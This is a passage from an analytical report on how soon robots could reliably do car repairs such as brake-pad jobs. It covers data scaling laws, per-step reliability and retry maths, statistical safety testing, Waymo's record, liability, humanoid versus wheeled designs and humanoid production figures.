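The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours, but the formula then gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data reduces it by about 0.002.

Better prediction also went with better performance on a real robot. The average score on five tasks, with credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or nearly 0.1 for each doubling of the hours of video. If this continued, the score would reach 1 at about 170,000 hours. But Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond their data, and the formula cannot hold forever because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

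Other groups have found similar patterns. *Motus2* reports a logarithmic law for models trained on between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of raw recordings, and *λ₀* (2026) fits one for humanoids that move around as well as handle objects. The kind of data also mattered in *λ₀*, where leaving out the training stage on whole-body human movement reduced real-world success by 40%, while leaving out the stage on hands reduced it by 12.5%. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits its robot results with a formula in which some error remains however much data the model gets.

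Generalist AI makes the strongest claim, that robotics is "no longer limited by data". It says GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, using only an hour of robot data for each result. These are the company's own figures, and it adds that GEN-1 does not solve all tasks and that some need a success rate above 99%.

Most of these laws describe how well a model predicts movements, which is not the same as doing the job. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, found that prediction error was not always a reliable guide to success, so they measured success directly. They trained a simulated robot arm to put a square peg into a square hole, varied the gap between the two, and calculated how many demonstrations the robot needed. Their formula is

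$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $P$ is the gap, and $m$ and $n$ are constants that depend on the success rate required. The constant $c$ is the smallest gap the system could ever manage. As $P$ approaches $c$, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm.

The table shows the formula's results for the peg, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The paper does not specify the base, but its two sets of fitted constants agree if the base is 2.

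| Gap between peg and hole | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations, because the example training runs that Xu and colleagues list used 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Even so, the trend is discouraging for learning precise work from recordings alone. A 4 mm gap is loose by a mechanic's standards, since a caliper bolt has well under a millimetre of play in its hole.

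Xu and colleagues also found ways to lower the limit without more data. Good sensors help, since removing the wrist camera raised $c$ to 3.85 mm. Cleaner demonstrations lowered $c$ to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator aligned the peg with several small corrections and succeeded 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the robot learned more from its successful attempts because they were less ambiguous. Apprentices who film brake jobs for a robot might do better to record simple, direct movements and discard the failures.

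These experiments were done in simulation, with narrow systems that learned only by imitation. Real robots have done tighter work with touch sensing or practice, such as the screwdriver task that allowed less than a millimetre of error. Xu and colleagues did not test whether broad pretraining lowers $c$. Their result is strong evidence against teaching narrow systems precise work by imitation alone, and it explains why the robots that succeed at such work usually rely on extra sensing or practice.

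### Old cars and the long tail

In 2022, before today's robot models, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus warned that AI problems look easier than they are because data is plentiful for common situations but scarce for rare ones. In his open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he argued that the AI of the time depended too much on data to cope with rare situations, and gave the example of a Tesla that drove into a parked jet. He thought a household robot would be much harder to build than a self-driving car, because roads are much the same from town to town, whereas every home is different.

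Thousands of new cars leave the factory almost identical, so in this respect they are like roads. After ten years of salt, accidents and repairs by different people, they vary more, as homes do.

A simple model shows how many rare conditions can limit a narrow system. Suppose 1,000 unusual conditions, such as a missing clip or a rounded bolt, can affect a brake job, and each turns up once in every 1,000 jobs, so the average job has one. Suppose also that a robot can handle any condition that appears at least once in its training recordings, and no others.

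| Brake jobs recorded | Conditions seen at least once | Jobs with nothing unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 95% |

At 43 minutes each, 3,000 brake jobs take about 2,150 hours, roughly one mechanic's working year, so it is feasible to record enough examples to cover the rare conditions in a common job. Rare jobs are harder to cover. If a garage replaces 50 water pumps a year, 60 garages would have to record for a year to get 3,000 examples. The model also underestimates the data a robot needs, because real conditions are not equally rare and one example of each is seldom enough.

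A broadly trained system might handle a condition missing from its recordings of brake jobs because its other training included something similar. In the model, if it could handle half of the unfamiliar conditions, 100 recordings would be enough for 64% of jobs instead of 40%. The question is how much robots benefit from such training in practice.

Some of the best evidence comes from a Toyota Research Institute comparison that covered 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. On nearly every task, a pretrained model did at least as well as a model trained only for that task. Epoch AI sees the result as a sign that robotics is repeating what happened to language models in the last decade, when adapting a general model began to work better than training a new one for each task.

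The study shows that broad training does not make a robot worse at individual tasks, and may make it better. It is weaker evidence that a robot would succeed on an old car, because the pretrained model still had extra training on each task and 96% of the trials were in simulation, where parts are rusty only if someone programs them to be.

Zheng and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They gave their robot one remote-controlled demonstration of unscrewing a bottle, along with 100 human demonstrations for each of three bottles. The task had not appeared in the earlier robot recordings. The robot succeeded 55% of the time. Models trained without the general human video, or without a later stage of matched human and robot recordings, failed. A mechanic with a camera and motion-tracking gloves could similarly supply the human demonstrations for a caliper bolt, and the robot might need very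 few of its own.

The choice of recordings can also help with rare cases. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that varying the objects and places in demonstrations improved a robot's ability to handle new ones much more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. Filming one brake job on each of 1,000 old cars should therefore teach a robot more than filming 1,000 brake jobs on the same car. In the Atlanta debate, Tedrake said that as his team's robots learned from more demonstrations of tasks such as slicing apples, they also began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming them to.

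Self-driving cars are a partial answer to Marcus. Goldberg notes that Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities, with remote operators guiding them through unfamiliar situations. So Waymo still faces a tail of unusual cases, but has made it small enough for people to handle.

Repair is easier than driving in one way, because the robot can stop when it meets something strange. A self-driving taxi may have to respond within a second, whereas a garage robot can photograph an unfamiliar bolt and call someone. This works only if the robot notices the problem. A missing clip or a caliper from another model may look normal to it, and it would then carry on and make a mistake.

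Marcus's argument is therefore strong against narrow systems, which encounter something new on most old cars unless someone has recorded thousands of examples. It is much weaker against broad systems doing supervised general repair, because people can deal with the exceptions. It remains strong against broad systems doing unaided general repair, because nobody has shown that broad training prepares a robot for conditions as unfamiliar as a badly repaired old car.

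### Moravec's paradox

Computers beat people at chess and Go, yet robots still struggle to pick up a glass. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Goldberg points out in his interview with The Robot Report that a robot must know exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them by the right amount. People tend to think such tasks are easy because they do them without effort.

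Goldberg said in the same September 2025 interview that no robot could change a light bulb. Within a year, Google DeepMind and *Motus2* both reported robots that screwed one in, with success rates of 36% and 90% respectively. Moravec's paradox describes the order in which machines have learned things so far, but it is little help in predicting how long the rest will take.

A common explanation is that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to see and move better, and only a short time playing chess, so the older skills take us less effort. *The data black hole at the center of AI* disputes part of this, arguing that the genome is too small to store such skills in detail and that evolution probably gave people a very efficient way of learning them. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes.

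If that is right, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could also learn to use its hands. Some people conclude that a generally intelligent AI, able to do most computer work, would soon master physical work too. People can drive cranes, fly drones and control robots remotely, so an AI with human abilities should be able to do the same. What one robot learned could also be copied instantly to others.

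This follows almost by definition if the AI learns as people do, but the essay doubts that today's AI does. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, and a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The essay estimates that self-driving cars needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Larger models would not solve this. The essay calculates from published scaling laws for language models that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed for the same performance only about tenfold.

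An AI could therefore learn to do most office work by training on huge amounts of data for each skill, and still need huge amounts of data for each repair skill. Progress in software would then be weak evidence of progress in repair, unless an AI that is good at research found a more efficient way to learn. Nobody knows how likely that is.

Another objection is that a large model, however intelligent, may react too slowly to control force, for example when a bolt starts to cross-thread or twist. But the model could do what a human engineer would and write a small, fast program that turns the wrench and stops when the torque levels off. Xu and colleagues note that traditional controllers used exact models of the robot and its surroundings to achieve high precision long before robots learned from data.

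This works when someone knows what the program should do, as in tightening a bolt with a torque wrench. It is much harder for a spring clip that the robot has to bend into place without seeing it, because nobody knows how to write down the right response to everything the robot might feel. A generally intelligent AI would have to learn this from experience, using sensors that can feel the clip. The AI might design those sensors, but someone would still have to build and test them.

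Moravec's paradox alone is therefore a weak argument against broad systems, and even narrow systems can already do some of the tasks it holds to be hard for machines. A general AI would still face the difficulty Brooks identified, which is work done by feel.

To test how much of the problem is intelligence, an experienced mechanic could remotely control a robot through the thirty steps of the brake-pad job, using only the cameras and sensors an AI would have. If the mechanic can do a step, the robot's body is good enough for it, and better software could probably take over. If the mechanic keeps failing, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors first. Failure would be weaker evidence, though, because robots can practise until they outperform the people who trained them, as Physical Intelligence's did when plugging in a cable.

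## From one successful repair to reliable repair

A robot that gets the whole brake-pad job right one time in five needs only about five takes to film a perfect job. Even ten good jobs in a row would leave a lot of doubt about its reliability, because a robot that botches one job in four has about a 6% chance of such a streak.

### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a robot does each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting all $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. The table gives this chance for one wheel (30 steps) and for both front wheels (54 steps).

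| Success per step | One wheel | Both front wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 21% | 6% |
| 99% | 74% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% |

Mechanics fail to fix the problem on somewhere between one visit in twenty and one in eight. To match them, the robot would have to get each step of the one-wheel job right 99.6 to 99.8% of the time. Xiaomi's robots reached a 98% success rate at placing nuts in a car factory, and a robot that did every step of the brake job that well would finish 55% of jobs correctly.

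Some repair steps are harder than others, and a robot can't complete a job more often than it completes the hardest step. A robot that never failed at 29 steps but could start the caliper bolt only half the time would finish half its jobs. Its average success rate per step would be above 98%, so that average is a poor guide to how often the whole repair succeeds.

Failures are not independent either, because rust that seizes one bolt has usually affected the others. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps on nine cars in ten, and at 91% on the tenth, which is badly rusted. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it now completes 88% of jobs successfully instead of 74%. It repairs 97% of the ordinary cars but only 6% of the rusty ones. A garage could use such a robot if someone could spot the rusty cars in advance and give them to a mechanic.

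### Noticing a mistake

The calculation so far treats every mistake as final, but a robot that drops a clip can pick it up. Let $d$ be the share of failures that the robot notices and retries once. A step then succeeds if it goes right the first time, or if it goes wrong, the robot notices, and the second attempt works:

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,d\,p$$

If $p$ is 99% and $d$ is 90%, $p'$ is 99.89%, and the success rate for the 30-step job rises from 74% to about 97%.

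| Success per attempt | No retries | Notices half its failures | Notices 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 45% | 80% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Noticing 90% of failures and retrying those steps once helps this job about as much as cutting each step's failure rate tenfold. Allowing more than one retry adds almost nothing. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot notices 90% of failures, unlimited retries would raise the job's success rate only from 96.8% to 97.0%, because the robot does not notice about eleven of every twelve failures that remain after one retry.

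This matters for supervised general repair, where the robot can call a person if its second attempt also fails. A robot that succeeds on 95% of attempts and notices 90% of its failures would call for help on about 6% of brake jobs, well under the milestone's limit of 20%. But it would return about 15% of cars with a mistake it had missed, which is over the milestone's 12% limit on repairs that need redoing.

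Many mistakes in repair are hard to notice. A caliper bolt tightened to half its specified torque looks the same as a properly tightened one, and the car brakes normally on the test drive. Vibration may then take weeks to loosen the bolt. A torn rubber boot lets in water, and the guide pin seizes the following winter. By then the car may be at another garage, and the robot's maker may never hear about the failure.

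A wrench that logs torque would detect the under-tightened bolt, and a camera could photograph each clip before the caliper covers it. Neither would reveal misplaced grease or a binding pin.

Some mistakes also show up only several steps later. If the pedal check at step 28 reveals a badly seated pad, the robot has to take the wheel off and redo much of the work. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable for a dropped clip, but a socket that slipped on a rounded bolt head will probably slip again, and each slip rounds the head further.

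### What each mistake costs

A success rate counts a dropped clip and a brake failure equally. The table uses invented figures to show why a garage cannot.

| Mistake | Frequency | Cost each time | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped clip, found and refitted | 1 job in 10 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Stripped thread in the bracket | 1 job in 100 | $200 | $2 |
| Brake failure on the road | 1 job in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 |

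The brake failure is a thousand times rarer than the dropped clip but accounts for almost 98% of the total cost. Its average cost per job would fall to that of the stripped thread only if the robot caused a brake failure in no more than one job in 500,000.

Designers can make some failures easier to fix without making them rarer. A robot that stops when a bolt feels stiff in the first turn may call for help more often, but a mechanic then spends a few minutes on the bolt instead of repairing a stripped thread. The robot can also spend longer on the few steps where a mistake is dangerous. Pumping the brake pedal until it is firm takes seconds and catches the gap left by pushing back the piston, but not a loose caliper bolt, which needs its own check.

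### How many repairs it takes to know

Suppose a robot does $n$ repairs without a dangerous mistake. If its true rate of such mistakes is $f$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives approximately

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a study has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, reports that it works well for more than 30 trials.

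| Failure rate to rule out | Repairs needed without a failure | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 147 years |

These times assume 43 minutes a job and 20 hours of work a day, so a robot that took three times as long as a mechanic on each job would take three times as long to finish the test. A hundred robots running the same software would finish in a hundredth of the time. If one repair fails, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 475 repairs instead of 300.

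The test for supervised general repair lasts three months, in which a robot doing five jobs each weekday would complete about 325. That is enough to tell whether 12% of its repairs need doing again. If none of the 325 was dangerous, the rate of dangerous mistakes would probably be below about 1 in 110. But a mechanic who did 500 brake jobs a year and made a dangerous mistake on 1 in 110 would endanger four or five customers a year, so the test could not show that the robot was safe.

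The medical guide also includes questions about how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed patients. Both apply to repairs. A week without complaints from 300 customers is weak evidence about bolts that take two months to work loose. Following every car for six months would help, but each major change to the robot's software would then need another six months of evidence.

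The research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

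A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, finds such calculations useful for exposing overoptimistic safety claims. But he thinks it more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to engineers' existing confidence, since nobody develops a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The maker of a repair robot can similarly build confidence by testing the torque wrench on a bench and having the robot tighten thousands of bolts on scrapped calipers, without repeating the rest of the job. This evidence is useful only to the extent that the test bolts resemble the ones on customers' cars.

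### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a robot going from impressive demonstrations to daily work among the public. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the history to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode in an early car from what is now Waymo, Google's sister company. It drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready.

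In October 2015 Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, gave a blind passenger, Steve Mahan, what it calls the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads without a driver. Five years later, and eleven years after Google started the project, it opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix (Waymo 2020).

Karpathy calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He says each nine takes about the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three.

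Each nine of reliability takes a lot of work, partly because failures become harder to find. Engineers can find failures every day in a system that fails once in ten drives, but they may need a whole fleet to find any in one that fails once in 10,000. The remaining failures also tend to have different causes, so fixing one removes only a small part of the total. The work per nine can stay constant only if the company tests about ten times as much for each nine as for the one before, which is why a large fleet matters.

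A repair robot that succeeds at 90% of steps would need two more nines, or 99.9%, to finish 97% of one-wheel brake jobs without retries. At the pace Karpathy describes, that would take between three and five years. This is an inference from driving, and nobody has measured how fast repair robots gain nines. The pace may also be hard to predict. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about when AI could sustain itself, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software was handling 99% of cases correctly, and that it proved very hard to predict how long 99.99% would take.

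### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by 2026, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record. Waymo drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger, so a reliable service can still be inefficient.

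Waymo's safety record is good. The company counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar streets. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that a person would report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

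Neither comparison shows how safe Waymo is on freeways, where it has had the most trouble recently, because the company's human benchmarks exclude them. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, it paused them in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled its vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July. In November, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states.

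A company with hundreds of millions of driverless miles wrongly thought it had fixed a problem. A reliability figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A repair robot with an excellent record on five-year-old cars would need a separate record on fifteen-year-old ones.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, ahead of Amazon's Zoox and Tesla. Tesla's Cybercab came under federal investigation one day after its launch in Austin.

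### Where repair differs from driving

Repair has some advantages over self-driving. A repair robot can stop and wait for help, and its mistakes mostly waste only minutes or dollars. Its maker can start with jobs where a mistake is harmless, and with better software than Waymo had. Patel argues that much of the decade spent on self-driving went on basic perception and common sense, which large pretrained models now provide with little extra work. Karpathy is not sure how much they provide, because they still make mistakes and have gaps that someone has to fill.

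Robots can be slow to spread even when their mistakes do little damage. Lee visited Starship, a company whose small delivery robots travel on pavements at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from common. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mixture of reliability, the labour needed to maintain the robots, and thin profits. All three would also apply to a robot in a garage.

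Repair is also harder because a mechanic has to touch things with the right force, while a driver mainly has to avoid touching them. Bad repairs are harder to detect too, since they may stay hidden for months, whereas a crash is obvious at once. Companies in the United States must report crashes involving self-driving cars to the federal government, and police records provide a benchmark for human drivers. Even so, IIHS researchers had to judge crash by crash which of 736 a person would have reported, and kept only 22%. Garages have no comparable duty to report faulty repairs, so anyone comparing robots with mechanics would first have to build a benchmark.

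Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, Lee's opponent in the debate, expects future systems to handle unfamiliar tasks by reading textbooks, doing the tasks badly at first and improving by trial and error. That could shorten the path to reliable repair for jobs where errors do little harm, but an error on a customer's seized caliper bolt may rule out a second attempt.

Robotaxis also show that people can still be part of the work after they leave the vehicle. Karpathy suspects that remote staff are more involved than passengers realise, though he says he does not know the details of Waymo's system. A remote worker can tell a taxi which lane to take when its software can't choose, but a robot with a stuck bolt may need someone on site to help with a wrench.

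### Liability and inspection

When careless work by a mechanic causes a crash, the injured person can usually claim against the garage. If a robot did the work, the fault might lie with the garage, the robot's manufacturer, the company that trained its software or the supplier of the part. The European Union's updated product liability rules treat software as a product. For products sold from December 2026, an injured person can claim against the maker of defective software without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm.

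A robot would leave better evidence than a mechanic does. It could store the torque and angle of every bolt and a photograph of every clip, which would help a court decide whether a bolt was loose when the car left the garage. The same records would help the manufacturer find a fault before it caused a second crash, but might also prove that the manufacturer was to blame.

Most American states do not license individual mechanics, and the usual professional certificates are voluntary. The law in those states would probably not stop a garage from using a robot on brakes, so the garage's insurer might decide whether it can. Insurers set prices from past claims, and a new robot has none. An insurer that wanted evidence that the robot makes no more than one dangerous mistake in 10,000 jobs would need to see about 30,000 jobs without one, so it would probably insist on a human check until then.

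Existing vehicle inspections would be a poor substitute. Britain's annual MOT test measures braking force, but the tester does not take anything apart, and the test may come eleven months after the repair. Aircraft maintenance is a better model. Airlines must have a second qualified person check certain critical work, such as work on the flight controls, before the aircraft flies again.

In a garage, that person would check the caliper bolts with a torque wrench before the robot put the wheel back on. Suppose the robot hands over 3% of its cars with a mistake it has not noticed, and the inspector catches 85% of those mistakes, about the share of planted faults that German garages found in ADAC's tests. Fewer than 0.5% of cars would then leave with a mistake.

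An inspector who sees 97 good jobs out of every 100 may stop looking carefully. IIHS describes this problem in partly automated cars, where drivers lose attention because supervising is monotonous, and many trust the system too much. The garage could plant faults in some of the robot's work, as ADAC did with its test cars, to measure how many the inspector catches. As the robot's record grows, the garage could switch to inspecting only a sample of its jobs, first for cabin filters and wiper blades, where a missed mistake does little harm, and last for brakes.

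## Whether the job needs a humanoid, and how soon enough robots could be built

An inspector can check a robot's brake job whatever the robot looks like. Special-purpose machines already do some routine car service, so that work doesn't need humanoids. It is less clear whether repair does.

### The case for a human shape

Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, who says the choice is between millions of types of robot, each with its own task, and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. A single humanoid design would spread the development cost across many trades, and garages could buy the robot without changing how they work.

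Garages suit people. Shelves and benches are at human height, tool handles fit human hands, and car designers usually leave room for a mechanic's hand and wrench around parts that wear out. Figure also argues that a humanoid can learn directly from everyday video, because it sees and moves much as people do.

These arguments mostly support human-sized arms and hands, and none requires legs. The cost-sharing argument applies to any general-purpose robot. Brooks adds that humanoids must match people at manipulation if they are to take over jobs as they exist now. A garage with a humanoid that can't fit a spring clip would still need a mechanic, as a garage with a tyre machine does.

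### What legs would add

Garage floors are flat, and a lift can raise a car to whatever height suits the robot. In the brake-pad job, a mechanic sits in the driver's seat only to press the pedal and to do the test drive. A small motorised press could work the pedal. Legs would help more with repairs at the roadside or in a customer's gravel driveway.

Legs also make it harder to pull on a wrench. When a robot pulls a wrench towards itself, the wrench pulls the robot towards the car. The robot stays upright only if its centre of mass is far enough behind its front toes:

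$$d \geq \frac{F h}{m g}$$

Here $d$ is that distance, $F$ is the pull, $h$ is the height of the wrench, and $mg$ is the robot's weight. Unitree's full-size H2 humanoid weighs 70 kg, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). To pull with 200 N at a height of 1 m, it would need its centre of mass 0.29 m behind its toes, or 0.48 m for the rusty bolt that takes 330 N.

Both distances are longer than a foot, so the robot has to put one foot well in front of the other or lean back. People do this without thinking. But when the bolt comes free, the robot loses the resistance it was leaning against and has to catch itself. A 200 kg wheeled base with its center of mass 0.3 m behind its front wheels could resist a pull of almost 600 N at that height without leaning, if its wheels lock and don't slide.

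### Standing next to a walking robot

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. People's springy tendons store energy and release it at the next step, but humanoids are stiff, and their motors correct a wobble by quickly putting a lot of energy into the legs. If the robot falls anyway, the legs swing with that energy and can seriously injure someone.

Feeling safe beside a small humanoid can lead people to underestimate the danger of a larger one. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks concludes that its movements take eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the taller robot's mass also drops twice as far. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m up, toppling to the floor releases about 620 joules, roughly as much as dropping a 23 kg tyre from 2.7 m.

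A garage bay is typically under 4 m wide, so a mechanic in the next bay would often be within Brooks's 3 metres.

Humanoid builders acknowledge the problem but expect to solve it. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that Digit's motors can now imitate the springs that earlier versions had in their legs. The commenter added that factories already keep many kinds of robot apart from people, so humanoids need no special treatment in the short term. They also said 24 months was a conservative plan for a Digit that can work safely among people in industry. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, answered that all timelines are conservative until they are not. The essay dates from September 2025, so the 24 months end in autumn 2027.

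Keeping people out would work for a robot that repairs cars overnight behind a locked door, but it is awkward for supervised general repair, where a mechanic may have to enter the bay on two jobs in ten. Before the mechanic enters, a humanoid could sit down, while a wheeled robot only has to stop. Brooks says safety approval is very hard to get even for wheeled robots, but they don't topple just because they lose power.

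### Other bodies

Brooks expects that by about 2040 "humanoid" will describe robots with wheels and one, two or three arms. He expects some to have five-fingered hands but many to have two-fingered grippers, possibly with cameras in their hands. This forecast suits his company, which has an interest in wheeled robots, but it is already coming true. People call BMW's AEON a humanoid even though it has wheels.

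For a garage, the simplest version is two arms on a heavy wheeled base. The arms could also hang from rails or attach to the lift, which would keep the floor clear and hold them steady when they pull. But arms attached to a lift can serve only that lift, whereas a wheeled robot can move to another car while the first waits for parts.

A robot with a wrist that changes tools would not need human-like hands for much of the work. The brake-pad job needs a wheel-nut driver, a ratchet, a torque wrench, a thickness gauge, a wire brush, a piston press, a grease applicator and a gripper. Twenty tool changes at 15 seconds each would add 5 minutes to a 43-minute job. The gripper would still have to install the springs and clips.

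Thin, snake-like arms with many small joints could reach places that no human hand can. Engineers already use them to look inside aircraft engines, but the arms are weak. Suppose a 0.6 m arm is bent by cables running 8 mm from its centre. To push sideways with 10 N at its tip, the arm has to resist 6 N·m at its base, so a cable must pull with 6 / 0.008 = 750 N. Pushing with 100 N would take 7,500 N, the weight of about three quarters of a tonne. Such an arm could find a leak behind an engine, and perhaps start a bolt, but it could not loosen a tight one.

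No robot of any shape has yet demonstrated the sixteen missing steps of the brake-pad job, so there is no direct evidence about which shape is best. The steps favour a heavy base, strong arms and good hands. Legs would help only with the test drive, so car repair probably does not have to wait for walking robots.

### Changing the car instead

Standard oil ports would help only with routine service. Carmakers could make repairs easier for robots by using one size of bolt head, pointing the bolts outwards, and choosing bolts that stay attached to the part when loose, so a robot can't drop them. Brake pads could come with their springs and clips in a single cartridge. A robot could scan a printed code on each part to find out which version it is and how tightly to fasten it.

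Apart from swappable batteries, no carmaker appears to have designed a car this way, probably because the carmaker would bear the cost while others, such as later owners and independent garages, would get most of the savings. Americans will buy about 16.1 million new vehicles in 2026, according to Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026). Spending $20 more on each would cost the industry $322 million a year, some of which carmakers would recover through cheaper warranty work. Codes and 3D drawings cost much less than new brakes, so they will probably come first.

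Old cars would delay the benefits even if every carmaker agreed. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), there are 289 million cars and light trucks on American roads, and owners scrap about 4.5% of them a year. The average age has since reached 13 years, according to 헤럴드경제's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper report that cites Nikkei. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* gives a nearly identical figure. The average was 10.4 years in 2008.

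The parts trade sees cars aged 6 to 14 as its best market, because that is when demand for repairs picks up. These cars make up about 38% of American vehicles. The table shows how quickly redesigned cars would spread if yearly sales stayed at 16.1 million.

| Years after the first redesigned cars | Share of all cars, if every model changes at once | Share of cars aged 6 to 14, if every model changes at once | Share of cars aged 6 to 14, if models change over seven years |
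|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 56% | 50% | 14% |
| 14 | 78% | 100% | 56% |

The second column is slightly too high, because it ignores redesigned cars that crash or wear out early. The last column is the most realistic, since carmakers replace their models one at a time. If redesigned cars first went on sale in 2030, they would make up about half of the cars aged 6 to 14 in 2044.

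The average car in the European Union is about 12.7 years old, according to Origo's *Brüsszel terve befuccsolt* (2026), but about 18 in Greece and 8 in Luxembourg. The average in China is under 7, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026). If carmakers redesign cars for robots, China would probably be the first of these places where most cars have the new design.

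### How many humanoids companies make now

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Chinese companies accounted for over 97% of shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

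These counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids worldwide and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Most buyers do not want humanoids for physical labor. Amusement parks, shops and other places that serve the public accounted for most of the recent growth, while IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials. The market leader, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its robots greet and guide visitors in theme parks, which does not prepare them for mechanical work such as loosening bolts.

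Companies plan to make far more. Hyundai wants to be able to build 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028, according to Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to build a million a year. Elon Musk expects the line to take at least a year to reach that rate, and deliveries to other companies to start around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

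### How fast production could grow

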